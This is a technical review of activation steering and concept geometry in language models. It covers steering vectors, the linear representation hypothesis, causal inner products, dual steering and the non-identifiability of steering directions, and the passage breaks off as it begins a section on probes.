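# Concept Spaces in Language Models: Whether Learned Representations Can Be Steered Toward Target Concepts

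## The claim, its parts and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that continues text, which it represents internally as long lists of numbers. Many researchers think these lists form a structured space in which concepts such as politeness, the French language or Tuesday have their own locations. On this view, a model acquires the space while learning to predict text, and anyone who can find a concept's location can change what the model writes by pushing its numbers toward that location. This steering works on average but fails on many individual inputs, and Braun (2025) set out to explain why in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. It is harder to tell whether such steering confirms the whole view, because the view combines several claims and evidence for one is often not evidence for the next.

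### From text to activations

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an ID number from a fixed vocabulary. In Braun's example, "cat" becomes 1777. A lookup table then converts the ID into a vector, an ordered list of numbers that the rest of the model works on. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from the surrounding text, so the vector for "bank" in "river bank" comes to differ from the one in "savings bank". The model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Llama 2-7B-Chat, the model Braun studied, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector.

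An *activation* is the list of numbers that a model computes for a token at a given layer. These numbers locate a point, just as two numbers locate a point on a sheet of paper and three locate a point in a room. A space with 4,096 dimensions is impossible to picture, but distance, direction and angle still have exact definitions there, and talk of a "space" of concepts relies only on those definitions.

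Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the *residual stream*. At any depth, it equals the token's original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Anything added at layer 13 therefore stays available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it, which is why a researcher can add something in the middle of the model and see an effect at the end. The additive design also means that no single coordinate has a built-in meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for a politeness *direction*, which may involve all the coordinates at once, rather than a single coordinate that represents politeness.

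### Pretraining and finetuning

The lookup table and the layers contain adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. Pretraining adjusts the weights over an enormous body of text so that the model assigns more probability to the token that actually comes next. This teaches the model more than word statistics. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires the multiplication procedure, and continuing a story about two rival colleagues requires some representation of what each wants. A model fresh from pretraining is a *base model*. Any further training is *finetuning*, and *post-training* is the series of finetuning stages that turns a base model into an assistant.

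*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually complete training figures for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtrained" them on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, then trained them in a shorter stage on long documents. Post-training consisted of supervised finetuning on example answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. For the larger model, which has 32 billion weights, training the base model took about 47 days and post-training about 9. The two phases overlap in content, because the midtraining data deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. A concept found in such a base model may therefore not have come from ordinary web text.

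Finetuning changes a model's weights, and prompting changes its input. *Activation steering* leaves both alone and changes the activations while the model runs.

### The basic steering recipe

A *concept*, here, is an attribute of text that can vary while others stay fixed, such as language, politeness or day of the week. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) uses a slightly narrower version, a directed pair such as male to female. To steer toward a concept, a researcher runs the model on texts that have it and on texts that lack it, records the activations at one layer, averages each group and subtracts:

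v = (average with the concept) − (average without it)

The result v is the *steering vector*. While the model processes a new text, the researcher adds it to the activation h at that layer, multiplied by a number a, the *steering strength*:

h' = h + a·v

In a simplified example, each activation has only two numbers. Three polite requests give (3, 2), (4, 1) and (5, 3), which average to (4, 2). Three curt ones give (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0), which average to (1, 1). The steering vector is (4, 2) − (1, 1) = (3, 1). With a strength of 1, a new curt request at (1, 2) moves to (4, 3), among the polite examples. With a strength of 0.5, it moves to (2.5, 2.5). A strength of −1 moves it to (−2, 1), past the curt examples and away from the polite ones. A strength of 10 moves it to (31, 12), far from every activation in the example. Braun lists this among the likely reasons why strong steering degrades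 a model's text, because the later layers have to process vectors unlike any they received in training.

Steering can also have an *off-target effect*, which is any change other than the one intended. Suppose the first number in the toy example tracks politeness and the second tracks length. The polite requests happened to be longer, so the steering vector has a 1 in its second place, and steering toward politeness will also make the text longer.

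Closely matched examples reduce the problem. In one of Braun's datasets, the model gets a question such as whether it would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, once with the impatient answer filled in and once with the patient one. The two texts differ only in a single letter, A or B, so topic and length cancel out when the activations at that letter are subtracted. Braun averaged the differences over 250 questions and added the result at layer 13. The result is still only an average over the contexts that someone thought to include. The blog Astral Codex Ten raises the possibility that a model might have several cat concepts in different directions, such as one each for biology, pets and metaphor. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) proposes a middle position, in which a concept's activation shifts with its context but the relations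 among the shifted versions stay consistent.

The recipe assumes that concepts correspond to directions in activation space, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. The recipe is crude but still used on large commercial models. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) cites work that extracted 171 emotion vectors from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by taking differences of averages.

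### Conceptual spaces and word vectors

The idea that concepts have a geometry is older than language models. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors developed it as a theory of human thought, but also meant it for machines. In *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, Gärdenfors (2004) wrote that neural networks mostly "lack a higher-level theory of representation", and proposed a geometric level of description between networks and symbols. His *conceptual spaces* consist of quality dimensions, some from the senses, like temperature, weight and pitch, and others from culture or science. An object is a point with a value on each dimension, and the distance between two points measures how dissimilar the objects are. The taste of a walnut is closer to that of a hazelnut than to that of popcorn, and orange is closer to yellow than to blue.

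In this theory, natural concepts are convex regions. A region is convex if everything between any two of its points also belongs to it, so if two shades both count as red, every shade between them does too. Convexity would make concepts easy to learn, because a learner could store one typical example of each, such as the average of the examples seen so far, and assign a new case to the concept with the nearest one. The steering recipe also reduces a concept to averages of examples. Hernández Conde, among others, criticizes the convexity requirement, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*. The requirement also depends on what "between" means. Tuesday is between Monday and Wednesday in the order of the week, but if the days form a ring in a space, the straight line from Monday to Wednesday may not pass through any point that represents a day.

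Engineers can deliberately build a conceptual space into a system. In *The Conceptual VAE*, Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues (2022) trained an image model on simple shapes labelled by colour, size, shape and position, using a training objective that tied each of these properties to its own dimension. Next-token prediction has no such requirement. If a language model's activations have anything like quality dimensions, the model learned them without sight or taste, because they help it predict text. *Cabbage Sweeter than Cake?* (2023) cites evidence for this possibility, a 2021 finding that language models' representations of colour words have the same layout as human perceptual colour space.

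The first well-known sign of usable geometry came from Word2Vec, a simpler neural network that Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013. It learns one vector per word by predicting words from their neighbours. Arithmetic on these vectors can solve analogies. For example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". This works if the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". Braun lists other pairs with roughly parallel steps, such as "actor" and "actress", "husband" and "wife", and "homme" and "femme". Such a step is a *concept direction*, a direction along which a concept varies. Subtracting "man" from "woman" is the steering recipe with one example on each side.

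The same arithmetic also revealed the first problem. "Programmer" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "homemaker", and "doctor" treated the same way lands near "nurse". The gender direction had picked up stereotypes from the training text, so moving a word along it also changed the profession. Word vectors are also a weak guide to modern models. Each word has one fixed vector whatever the sentence, but a concept like truthfulness is a property of statements. In a language model, many nonlinear steps also lie between an activation in the middle layers and the output word. The analogies made it reasonable to look for directions in those layers, but they support little beyond that.

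### Four claims in one

The view described at the start splits into four claims.

1. The structure claim: activations vary in an orderly way with concepts.
2. The use claim: the model's own computation depends on that order.
3. The control claim: an intervention can reach a chosen concept, the *target concept*, without disturbing the rest.
4. The selection claim: pretraining supplies the concepts, and finetuning or steering mostly chooses among them.

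One part of the claim can be true while another is false. A model has structure without use if a classifier can read a text's language from a layer but later computation never draws on that information. It can also have use without control, since it may rely on a concept that the available steering vector captures badly. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that hundreds of concepts looked unsteerable until the researchers changed the tokens and layers from which they extracted the vectors. A failed attempt at steering is therefore poor evidence that the concept is missing. Even when steering works, a strong enough intervention might have produced the desired output through computation that the model never performs on ordinary text. Steering a finished assistant successfully also doesn't settle the selection claim,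 because the concept could have entered the model at any stage of training.

The selection claim has a more general ancestor, the "superficial alignment hypothesis" of Zhou and colleagues (2023), which holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learned almost entirely during pre-training". Critics replied that on many tasks performance keeps improving through a great deal of finetuning, and the two sides had no agreed measure of what would count as superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, supplied one: the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. The program may contain a prompt, some finetuning data or a few altered weights, and all of it counts toward the length. If the model already holds nearly everything the task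 needs, the program can be short. (Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the measured lengths are upper bounds.)

They tested mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following on models with 3 to 32 billion weights. Programs of about 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks, which favours the selection view. But getting the best performance out of a model that had only been pretrained could take programs of megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training cut the length needed for the same performance by several orders of magnitude. Picking one option out of a million takes only twenty bits, so a gigabyte program has room to do much more than select an existing ability. The result fits a weaker version of the selection claim, in which pretraining makes an ability reachable and post-training makes it much easier to reach. The result is also about tasks,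 and individual concepts may behave differently. Marks and colleagues apply the selection idea to the characters a model can enact, and Anthropic itself has questioned whether their account will stay accurate as post-training grows longer and more intensive.

Mathematical results and studies that read activations address claims about structure. Experiments that change activations, including those inside commercial models, address claims about use and control. Testing claims about selection requires comparing training stages or altering the training data. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) compared training stages, following 12 concepts across 19 saved stages of pretraining.

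### What "navigable" can mean

Researchers who say that one can move around in a concept space may mean that steering reaches its target, that it passes through sensible states on the way, or that it leaves everything else unchanged. Most of the disagreement over the control claim arises because studies differ in which of these they measure.

When concepts lie on a curve, steering can reach the target without following a sensible path. For example, if spring is at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), the straight line from spring to autumn runs through (0, 0), which is equally far from all four seasons and resembles none of them. A route around the circle through summer also ends at autumn, so a test that checks only the destination cannot tell the two paths apart. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft,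 Rager and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern with weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering in a straight line made the model's probabilities jump between days that are not neighbours, while steering along a curve fitted to its ordinary activations moved through the days in order. The shape of that curve is in dispute, and *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) revisits it.

Leaving everything else unchanged is the hardest of the three parts to define. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a model rate how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting a story was after each sentence, and then steered its activations toward one emotion at a time. The ratings for related emotions also changed, in ways predicted by the layout of the emotions in the space. Such changes are almost unavoidable if distance in the space means dissimilarity, since a happier story is usually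 less sad. "Everything else" can therefore only sensibly mean everything except the changes that come with the target concept, and a study has to state which changes it counts as damage.

When the target concept is broad, we need a finer test of whether steering has reached it. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for concepts with many possible values, scores a representation on exclusivity (whether it captures only the target concept) and completeness (whether it covers the whole concept). A steering vector for "animal" that made a model write about dogs every time would score well on exclusivity but poorly on completeness.

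## What mathematical results say about concepts as directions

The steering recipe assumes that a concept such as "female" has a direction. That could mean that the steps from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman" are parallel, that a linear formula can read the concept from an activation, or that adding a vector changes only that concept. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) defined each meaning exactly in a simplified model and proved how the three are related.

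### Reading a concept and changing it

The simplified model is the last step of a real one. The layers have already turned the text into a single vector h, and the model stores an output vector u for every word in its vocabulary. A word's score, called its *logit*, is the dot product h·u: multiply matching entries and add the results. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the total. In a comparison of two words the total cancels, which leaves

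log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h·(u(queen) − u(king))

The left side is the log-odds of "queen" against "king". Most of the theory follows from this one line.

Park, Choe and Veitch define a concept by *counterfactual pairs*, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as king and queen or man and woman. Two concepts are *causally separable* if every combination of their values exists. Gender and language are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because no word is both French and Russian.

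A concept has a direction in the output space if the differences within all its pairs are positive multiples of one vector g. The equation above then makes the log-odds of every pair proportional to h·g. So g works as a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a concept from activations. A trained probe for French could partly detect men if French texts in the training data were mostly about men, but g avoids this problem because it depends only on the word pairs.

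The contexts "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England" should lead to next words that differ only in gender. A concept has an input direction s if, across all such pairs of contexts for that concept, the differences between the two contexts' vectors are positive multiples of s. Park, Choe and Veitch proved that s has a positive dot product with the target concept's g and a zero dot product with the g of every separable concept. For gender, adding s to h therefore raises the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing the odds of "roi" against "king".

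The best vector for reading a concept can differ from the best vector for steering it. Consider a toy vocabulary that represents each word with two numbers, where king is (0, 0), queen is (1, 0), roi is (1, 1) and reine is (2, 1). The gender step is (1, 0) in both languages, and the language step is (1, 1) for both genders. Adding the gender step to h raises the log-odds of both "queen" and "roi" against "king" by 1, so it changes language as well as gender. Adding (1, −1) still raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 1 but leaves those of "roi" against "king" unchanged. The best vector for steering gender is therefore (1, −1), although the best for reading it is (1, 0).

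### Why ordinary angles can mislead

In the toy vocabulary, the gender and language steps meet at 45 degrees, but this angle has no meaning because it can change without affecting the model's predictions. If we replace every word vector (a, b) with (a − b, b) and every context vector (p, q) with (p, p + q), all the dot products stay the same, so the model assigns the same probabilities to every word in every context. The two steps become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. Training rewards only the probabilities, so it does not favor either version. The cosine between the steps, a common measure of similarity that is 1 for parallel vectors, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, falls from 0.71 to 0.

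Parallel steps stay parallel under such a change, and a steering vector computed as a difference of averages still has the same effect. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them. A model's behaviour can therefore determine whether a concept has a direction, even when it doesn't determine the angle between two directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

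To make angles meaningful, Park, Choe and Veitch replaced the ordinary dot product with a different inner product, or rule for computing angles. They define a *causal inner product* as one that makes every pair of causally separable concepts perpendicular. In the toy vocabulary, it takes the form x·My, where M is the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying the gender step (1, 0) by M gives (1, −1), which is the steering vector. They proved that a causal inner product always converts the vector used to read a concept into the vector used to change it.

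Park, Choe and Veitch estimate M in a real model by inverting the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which records how the vectors' entries vary together across the vocabulary. (For the four toy words, this gives exactly four times M.) They assume that knowing whether a word drawn at random from the vocabulary is French tells one little about its gender. The theorem also requires as many mutually separable concepts as the space has dimensions. Even then, it leaves one scale per dimension undetermined, and they set all of these scales to one because they had no principle for choosing them.

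"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested the theory on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion weights, using 27 concepts, most of them from a standard analogy test. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, word pairs lined up with the average of the concept's other pairs much better than random word pairs did. A direction computed only from French and Spanish word pairs separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the gender direction did not. After "Long live the", steering toward "female" made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. It also brought in "lady" and "woman", which are female but finish the sentence oddly.

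Defining concepts by word pairs leaves out many concepts that people want to steer. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs, and that a single pair can fit several concepts. For example, king and queen differ in gender but are also different playing cards. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives another example of a concept with no counterfactual pair, the Golden Gate Bridge, for which researchers found a feature inside a commercial model.

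### Categories and hierarchies

Some concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to these concepts by requiring that steering toward "animal" make animal words more likely without changing the odds of "dog" against "cat", or of a mammal against a bird. Adding a steering vector s to a context vector shifts the log-odds of two words by s·(u₁ − u₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the words' unembedding vectors. The odds of "dog" against "cat" therefore stay fixed only if s has the same dot product with both. A perfect animal vector has one dot product with all animal words and another with all other words, and a suitable choice of origin makes the second one zero. This gives the concept vector a definite length, so it makes sense to add and subtract such vectors.

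Right angles then represent hierarchy. The vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular part that distinguishes birds from other animals. If animal is (1, 0), bird could be (1, 1) and mammal (1, −1). The step from mammal to bird is (0, 2), which is perpendicular to animal, so a push toward "animal" doesn't favour one over the other. A category with several values forms a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one corner for each value, so four kinds of animal would form a tetrahedron.

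The main tests used Google's Gemma-2B and WordNet, a database that sorts words into categories and subcategories. On average, steering from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 and changed the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words by only −0.06. These averages support the theory better than the individual word pairs do. The second change had a standard deviation of 1.2, so the log-odds for many reptile–mammal pairs rose or fell by a noticeable fraction of the intended effect.

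*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, applied the same code to categories that should have no such structure, including one containing toasters, penguins, jelly, cacti and submarines. These nonsense categories produced the same right angles and polytopes as the animals, and so did animal words with random vectors. Joy and sadness looked perpendicular, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions.

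The critique gives two reasons why the vectors are nearly perpendicular. The estimated causal inner product rescales the space so that word vectors spread equally in all directions, which pushes them toward being perpendicular. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are also nearly perpendicular already, with a typical cosine of about 1/√d in d dimensions, or 0.02 for the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B. Nearly any set of categories will also seem to form a polytope, because a random point in such a space almost never falls inside a shape whose corners are other random points.

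Nested categories can also create right angles by arithmetic alone, whatever the words mean. Suppose three words are at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), all three are "bleggs", as in the critique, and the first is also a "lant". The average blegg is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Subtracting it from the lant gives (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), which is perpendicular to the average blegg.

Park replied that the original experiments had lacked baselines, and added some. Pairing each concept with a randomly chosen parent gave cosines far from zero, so high dimension was not the whole explanation. Shuffling the word vectors preserved the right angles, which confirmed the effect of nesting. The decisive test removed the nesting by estimating every concept from its own random 70% of words. The shuffled vectors then gave cosines of around −0.2, while the real ones stayed close to zero. An earlier post, *The Geometry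 of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, had plotted joy and sadness. Park computed the cosine between them as 0.22, so they are neither perpendicular nor opposite. A mildly positive value makes sense if both share an "emotion" part, but it is a problem for anyone hoping to produce sadness by subtracting joy.

The right angles therefore seem to reflect something real about word meanings, although they are much weaker evidence than they first appeared to be. The polytopes are not evidence of anything learned. Park argued that they follow naturally once concept vectors have lengths, but this is also true for nonsense categories.

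### Where the geometry comes from

Several proofs trace the surviving structure to how often words occur near one another. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start with simple word embeddings such as Word2Vec. Earlier work had shown that one can compute these vectors from a table with a row and a column for every word. Each entry is roughly

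log [P(i and j together) / (P(i) × P(j))]

so it is positive when two words occur together more often than chance would predict. The coordinates of the word vectors come from the table's leading eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a pattern of numbers across the words that keeps its shape when the table multiplies it and changes only in size.

For example, suppose a table of counts gives each season 3 with itself, 1 with each neighbour and 0 with the opposite season. In the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, the patterns (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) are both eigenvectors, because multiplying either one by the table triples it. A third eigenvector has a larger eigenvalue, but it is the same for all four seasons and so does not separate them. Using each season's entries in the first two patterns as coordinates puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1).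 The table of counts alone is therefore enough to produce the season circle from the previous section.

Karkada and colleagues proved that if the co-occurrence of two words depends only on the distance in time or space between the things they name, the eigenvectors of the co-occurrence matrix are waves. Months then form a closed loop, years form a rippling curve, and a linear formula can recover the latitude and longitude of cities from their representations. The predicted shapes matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models. When the researchers deleted every sentence in which the names of two months appeared together, the months still formed a loop, because many other words also vary with the time of year and carry the same information.

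Attributes with discrete values give straight, parallel steps instead. Karkada and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that the analogy of king and queen follows if nearly independent attributes, such as gender, control which words occur together. For hierarchies, Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, assumed that words closer together in WordNet co-occur more often, and checked that they do. They proved that, under this assumption, the leading eigenvectors separate broad branches first and finer ones later. In a small tree of organisms, one eigenvector separates plants from animals, and the next two separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. The same order appeared in Word2Vec and in Gemma-2B's output vectors. On this account, the near-right angles that Park, Choe and colleagues found are a by-product of how often words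 occur together, and the model needs no special mechanism for hierarchy.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) attributes linear representations partly to the training method. It models text as words generated by hidden concepts. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, tends to settle on some solutions over others that predict equally well. In the paper's model of text, that tendency and next-token prediction together favour linear representations. The same tendency makes independent concepts nearly perpendicular under the ordinary dot product, which may be why plain cosines are often informative even though the training objective doesn't require them to be.

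These results support one part of the selection claim, that pretraining supplies the concepts, at least for concepts that leave a clear trace in word counts. They also weaken one common argument for the use claim. Word2Vec represents the months in a circle even though it has no later layers that could use the circle, so finding one in a language model is not evidence that the model computes with it. The proofs are of little help with honesty or sycophancy, because no small set of words identifies either concept.

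### How many concepts fit

A space with d dimensions holds at most d mutually perpendicular directions. Suppose that some combination of nonzero, mutually perpendicular vectors, c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, adds up to zero. Taking the inner product with v₁ removes every term but the first, so c₁ must be zero, and the same argument applies to the other coefficients. The vectors are therefore linearly independent, and a d-dimensional space can't contain more than d linearly independent vectors. This proof works for any inner product, so the same limit applies under the causal inner product.

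Llama 2-7B has 4,096 dimensions. If it represents 4,097 concepts that can all vary freely, at least two of them must overlap, so separable concepts cannot all be perpendicular. In a plane, three concepts overlap least when they lie along lines 60 degrees apart. Moving a representation by 1 along any of these lines then moves it by half as much along the other two.

Overlap is much less severe in high dimensions. The LessWrong critique cites the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/64. A model could store far more than 4,096 concepts this way if few are active at once. But small overlaps add up. If 400 other concepts are active with equal strength and random signs, their combined interference with a given concept is typically about √400/64, or 0.31,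 of that concept's signal.

### Disturbing the other concepts least

If some overlap is unavoidable, the realistic aim is to change the target concept while disturbing the others as little as possible, which requires a way to measure the disturbance. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) propose measuring it in the model's output probabilities. They criticize the earlier tests, two of which involved several of the same researchers, for relying on log-odds.

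Suppose that after "He is my" a model gives "father" a probability of 0.6, "mother" 0.2 and "friend" 0.2. Steering toward "female" multiplies the odds of "mother" against "father" by nine and leaves the odds of "friend" against "father" unchanged. The new probabilities are about 0.23, 0.69 and 0.08. This steering fully passes the log-odds test, yet the probability of "friend", which has nothing to do with gender, falls by more than half. Ideally, the probabilities would be 0.2 for "father", 0.6 for "mother" and still 0.2 for "friend".

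*Dual steering* aims for that outcome. For any context vector h, let φ(h) be the average of all the word vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model gives those words at h. Ordinary steering adds a multiple of the probe vector β to h. Dual steering adds it to φ(h) and then looks for the context vector that has this new average. The two methods correspond to different ways of averaging context vectors. In an image model, directly averaging the vectors for "a black dog" and "a white dog" favours pictures of a black-and-white dog, which fit both descriptions. Averaging their φ values instead gives an even mixture of pictures of black dogs and pictures of white dogs.

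Park, Nief and colleagues proved that, among all context vectors with the desired probe reading, dual steering finds the one whose output probabilities have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original ones. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The main step of the proof uses its gradient with respect to h, which is φ(h) − φ(h₀), where h₀ is the starting point. Where the divergence is smallest for a fixed h·β, the gradient must be a multiple of β, so φ(h) = φ(h₀) + tβ for some number t.

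The conclusion that concepts other than the target move least requires two more assumptions. The first is that the probe reading completely determines the probability of the target concept. The second is that the target concept is independent of everything else in the output, so that "father" and "mother" split their share in the same ratio as "uncle" and "aunt". The total divergence then separates into a part for the target concept and a part for everything else. The first part is the same for all candidates, so minimizing the total minimizes the second.

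In practice, the algorithm takes small steps, multiplying the probe vector at each step by the inverse of the word vectors' covariance. This is nearly the formula for the causal inner product, but here the covariance weights each word by its current probability. The best direction therefore changes as the output changes, and a fixed steering vector cannot follow it. When the model assigns almost all the probability to one word, the covariance is nearly zero, so the method first has to shift some probability to other words.

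Tests on Gemma-3-4B and the image-and-text model MetaCLIP-2 covered concepts such as English to French and dog to cat. Ordinary and dual steering both reached the target, but dual steering preserved the remaining probabilities better on all three measures. Ordinary steering did fairly well when its vector was a plain difference of average activations, as in the basic recipe. All the experiments changed the final vector, but most steering takes place in the middle layers. The assumption about the probe is also strong, and Park, Nief and colleagues note that it is not guaranteed to hold once steering moves away from the data used to build the probe.

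### Whether a working vector is the right one

Suppose adding a vector in a middle layer makes a model more polite. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that infinitely many other vectors would have the same effect, so this result does not show that the vector is the model's politeness direction.

Their argument uses the Jacobian J, a matrix that records how much each logit changes when each entry of the activation changes slightly. For a small strength a, adding a·v to an activation changes the logits by about a·Jv. The *null space* of J contains every vector that J turns into zero. If n is in the null space, then J(v + n) = Jv, so v and v + n have the same effect on the logits to first order.

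With three activation entries and two logits, let J have the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The steering vector v = (2, 0, 0) changes the logits by (2, 0), while the vector n = (1, 1, −1) changes neither logit. Subtracting n twice from v gives (0, −2, 2), which is perpendicular to v but also changes the logits by (2, 0). Subtracting n three times gives (−1, −3, 3), which points partly opposite to v but has the same effect, so the output alone cannot distinguish v from either of these vectors.

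The algebra is correct, but it requires J to have a nontrivial null space, and a real model may not have a useful one. J has a row for every word in the vocabulary, so it has many more rows than columns, and its null space could contain only the zero vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on earlier work suggesting that such matrices are close to having a nontrivial null space. J also differs from prompt to prompt, so a vector in the null space for one prompt may be outside it for the next. Their own estimate of the null space counts the dimensions along which activations vary across 200 prompts, about 60 of 4,096 in Llama. With one activation per prompt, the count could not have exceeded 199 in any model. The estimate is also based on where activations vary rather than where the output is insensitive, and they acknowledge that they did not check whether the two coincide.

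They ran behavioural tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait they computed v from 50 pairs of prompts, added a random vector of length one perpendicular to v, and had classifiers score the outputs. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. The average d was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

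This is weak evidence for the conclusion. Adding a perpendicular vector leaves all of v in place, so the test shows only that steering still works when a small vector is added, not that another vector could replace v. If v is ten units long, adding one perpendicular unit turns it by less than six degrees. A vector perpendicular to v also need not lie in the null space. In the example above, (0, 2, 0) is perpendicular to v and just as long, and it changes the logits by (0, 2), which is as large as the change v causes.

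Venkatesh and Kurapath's measurements suggest that the perpendicular vectors had a substantial effect on the logits. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as v to v moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as steering with v had. They emphasize instead that this is only 0.47 to 0.73 times the change from replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But the random vector lies about √2 times as far from v as the sum does, so a model equally sensitive in every direction would give a ratio of about 0.71. Qwen's ratios are close to that, at 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's are lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, and may reflect some real insensitivity.

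A second test did compare different vectors. For each trait, Venkatesh and Kurapath computed one vector as a difference of averages and another as the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet Cohen's d between the resulting outputs never exceeded about 0.25. The lowest cosine, −0.54, was between two sentiment vectors for Llama, whose outputs differed by a d of 0.19. Null-space differences could produce this result, but so could two vectors that barely affect sentiment at the strength used, since both outputs would then resemble unsteered text. Venkatesh and Kurapath report that their steering vectors do shift behaviour as intended, but the figures in this test compare the two steered outputs only with each other. Telling the explanations apart would require measuring each vector's effect relative to unsteered text for every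 trait.

However, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness when the perpendicular test was repeated across different kinds of prompts. The paper attributes this to noisy classifiers, but noise would normally make d smaller by increasing the standard deviation in its denominator.

The modest version of their conclusion, that successful steering does not by itself identify a unique direction, still holds because it depends only on the algebra. Claiming that the model *represents* politeness along v requires further evidence, such as measurements of its ordinary activations. Steering doesn't require a unique direction, though, and if many vectors make a model polite, it is easier to find one of them.

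### From proofs to real models

The ambiguity mostly disappears at the final layer, because the logits are exact dot products of that layer's output with the word vectors. Adding a vector there leaves the output probabilities unchanged only if it has the same dot product with every word vector in the vocabulary. Park, Choe and Veitch obtain a unique steering direction by assuming enough separable concepts to span every dimension. Both the uniqueness and the guarantees about other concepts hold for the step from the final layer to the logits. A vector added at layer 13 of 32 passes through 19 more nonlinear layers first, and neither the causal inner product nor dual steering has an established counterpart at intermediate layers.

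The proofs settle some questions for any model with a softmax output, such as whether training on probabilities alone can determine the angles between concepts. Researchers have to measure whether a given concept has a direction at a given layer, and the answer may change as models change. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* contrasts the field with physics, where the universe stays the same while researchers collect evidence.

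## What reading activations finds: probes, feature dictionaries and shared structure

Researchers test whether politeness has a direction at layer 13 of a real model by recording activations there and looking for one. This doesn't change the model's computation, so the results are direct evidence about the structure claim but only indirect evidence about the use claim.

### What a probe measures

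A probe takes a weighted sum of an activation's entries and turns it into a probability:

P(concept) = σ(w·h + b)

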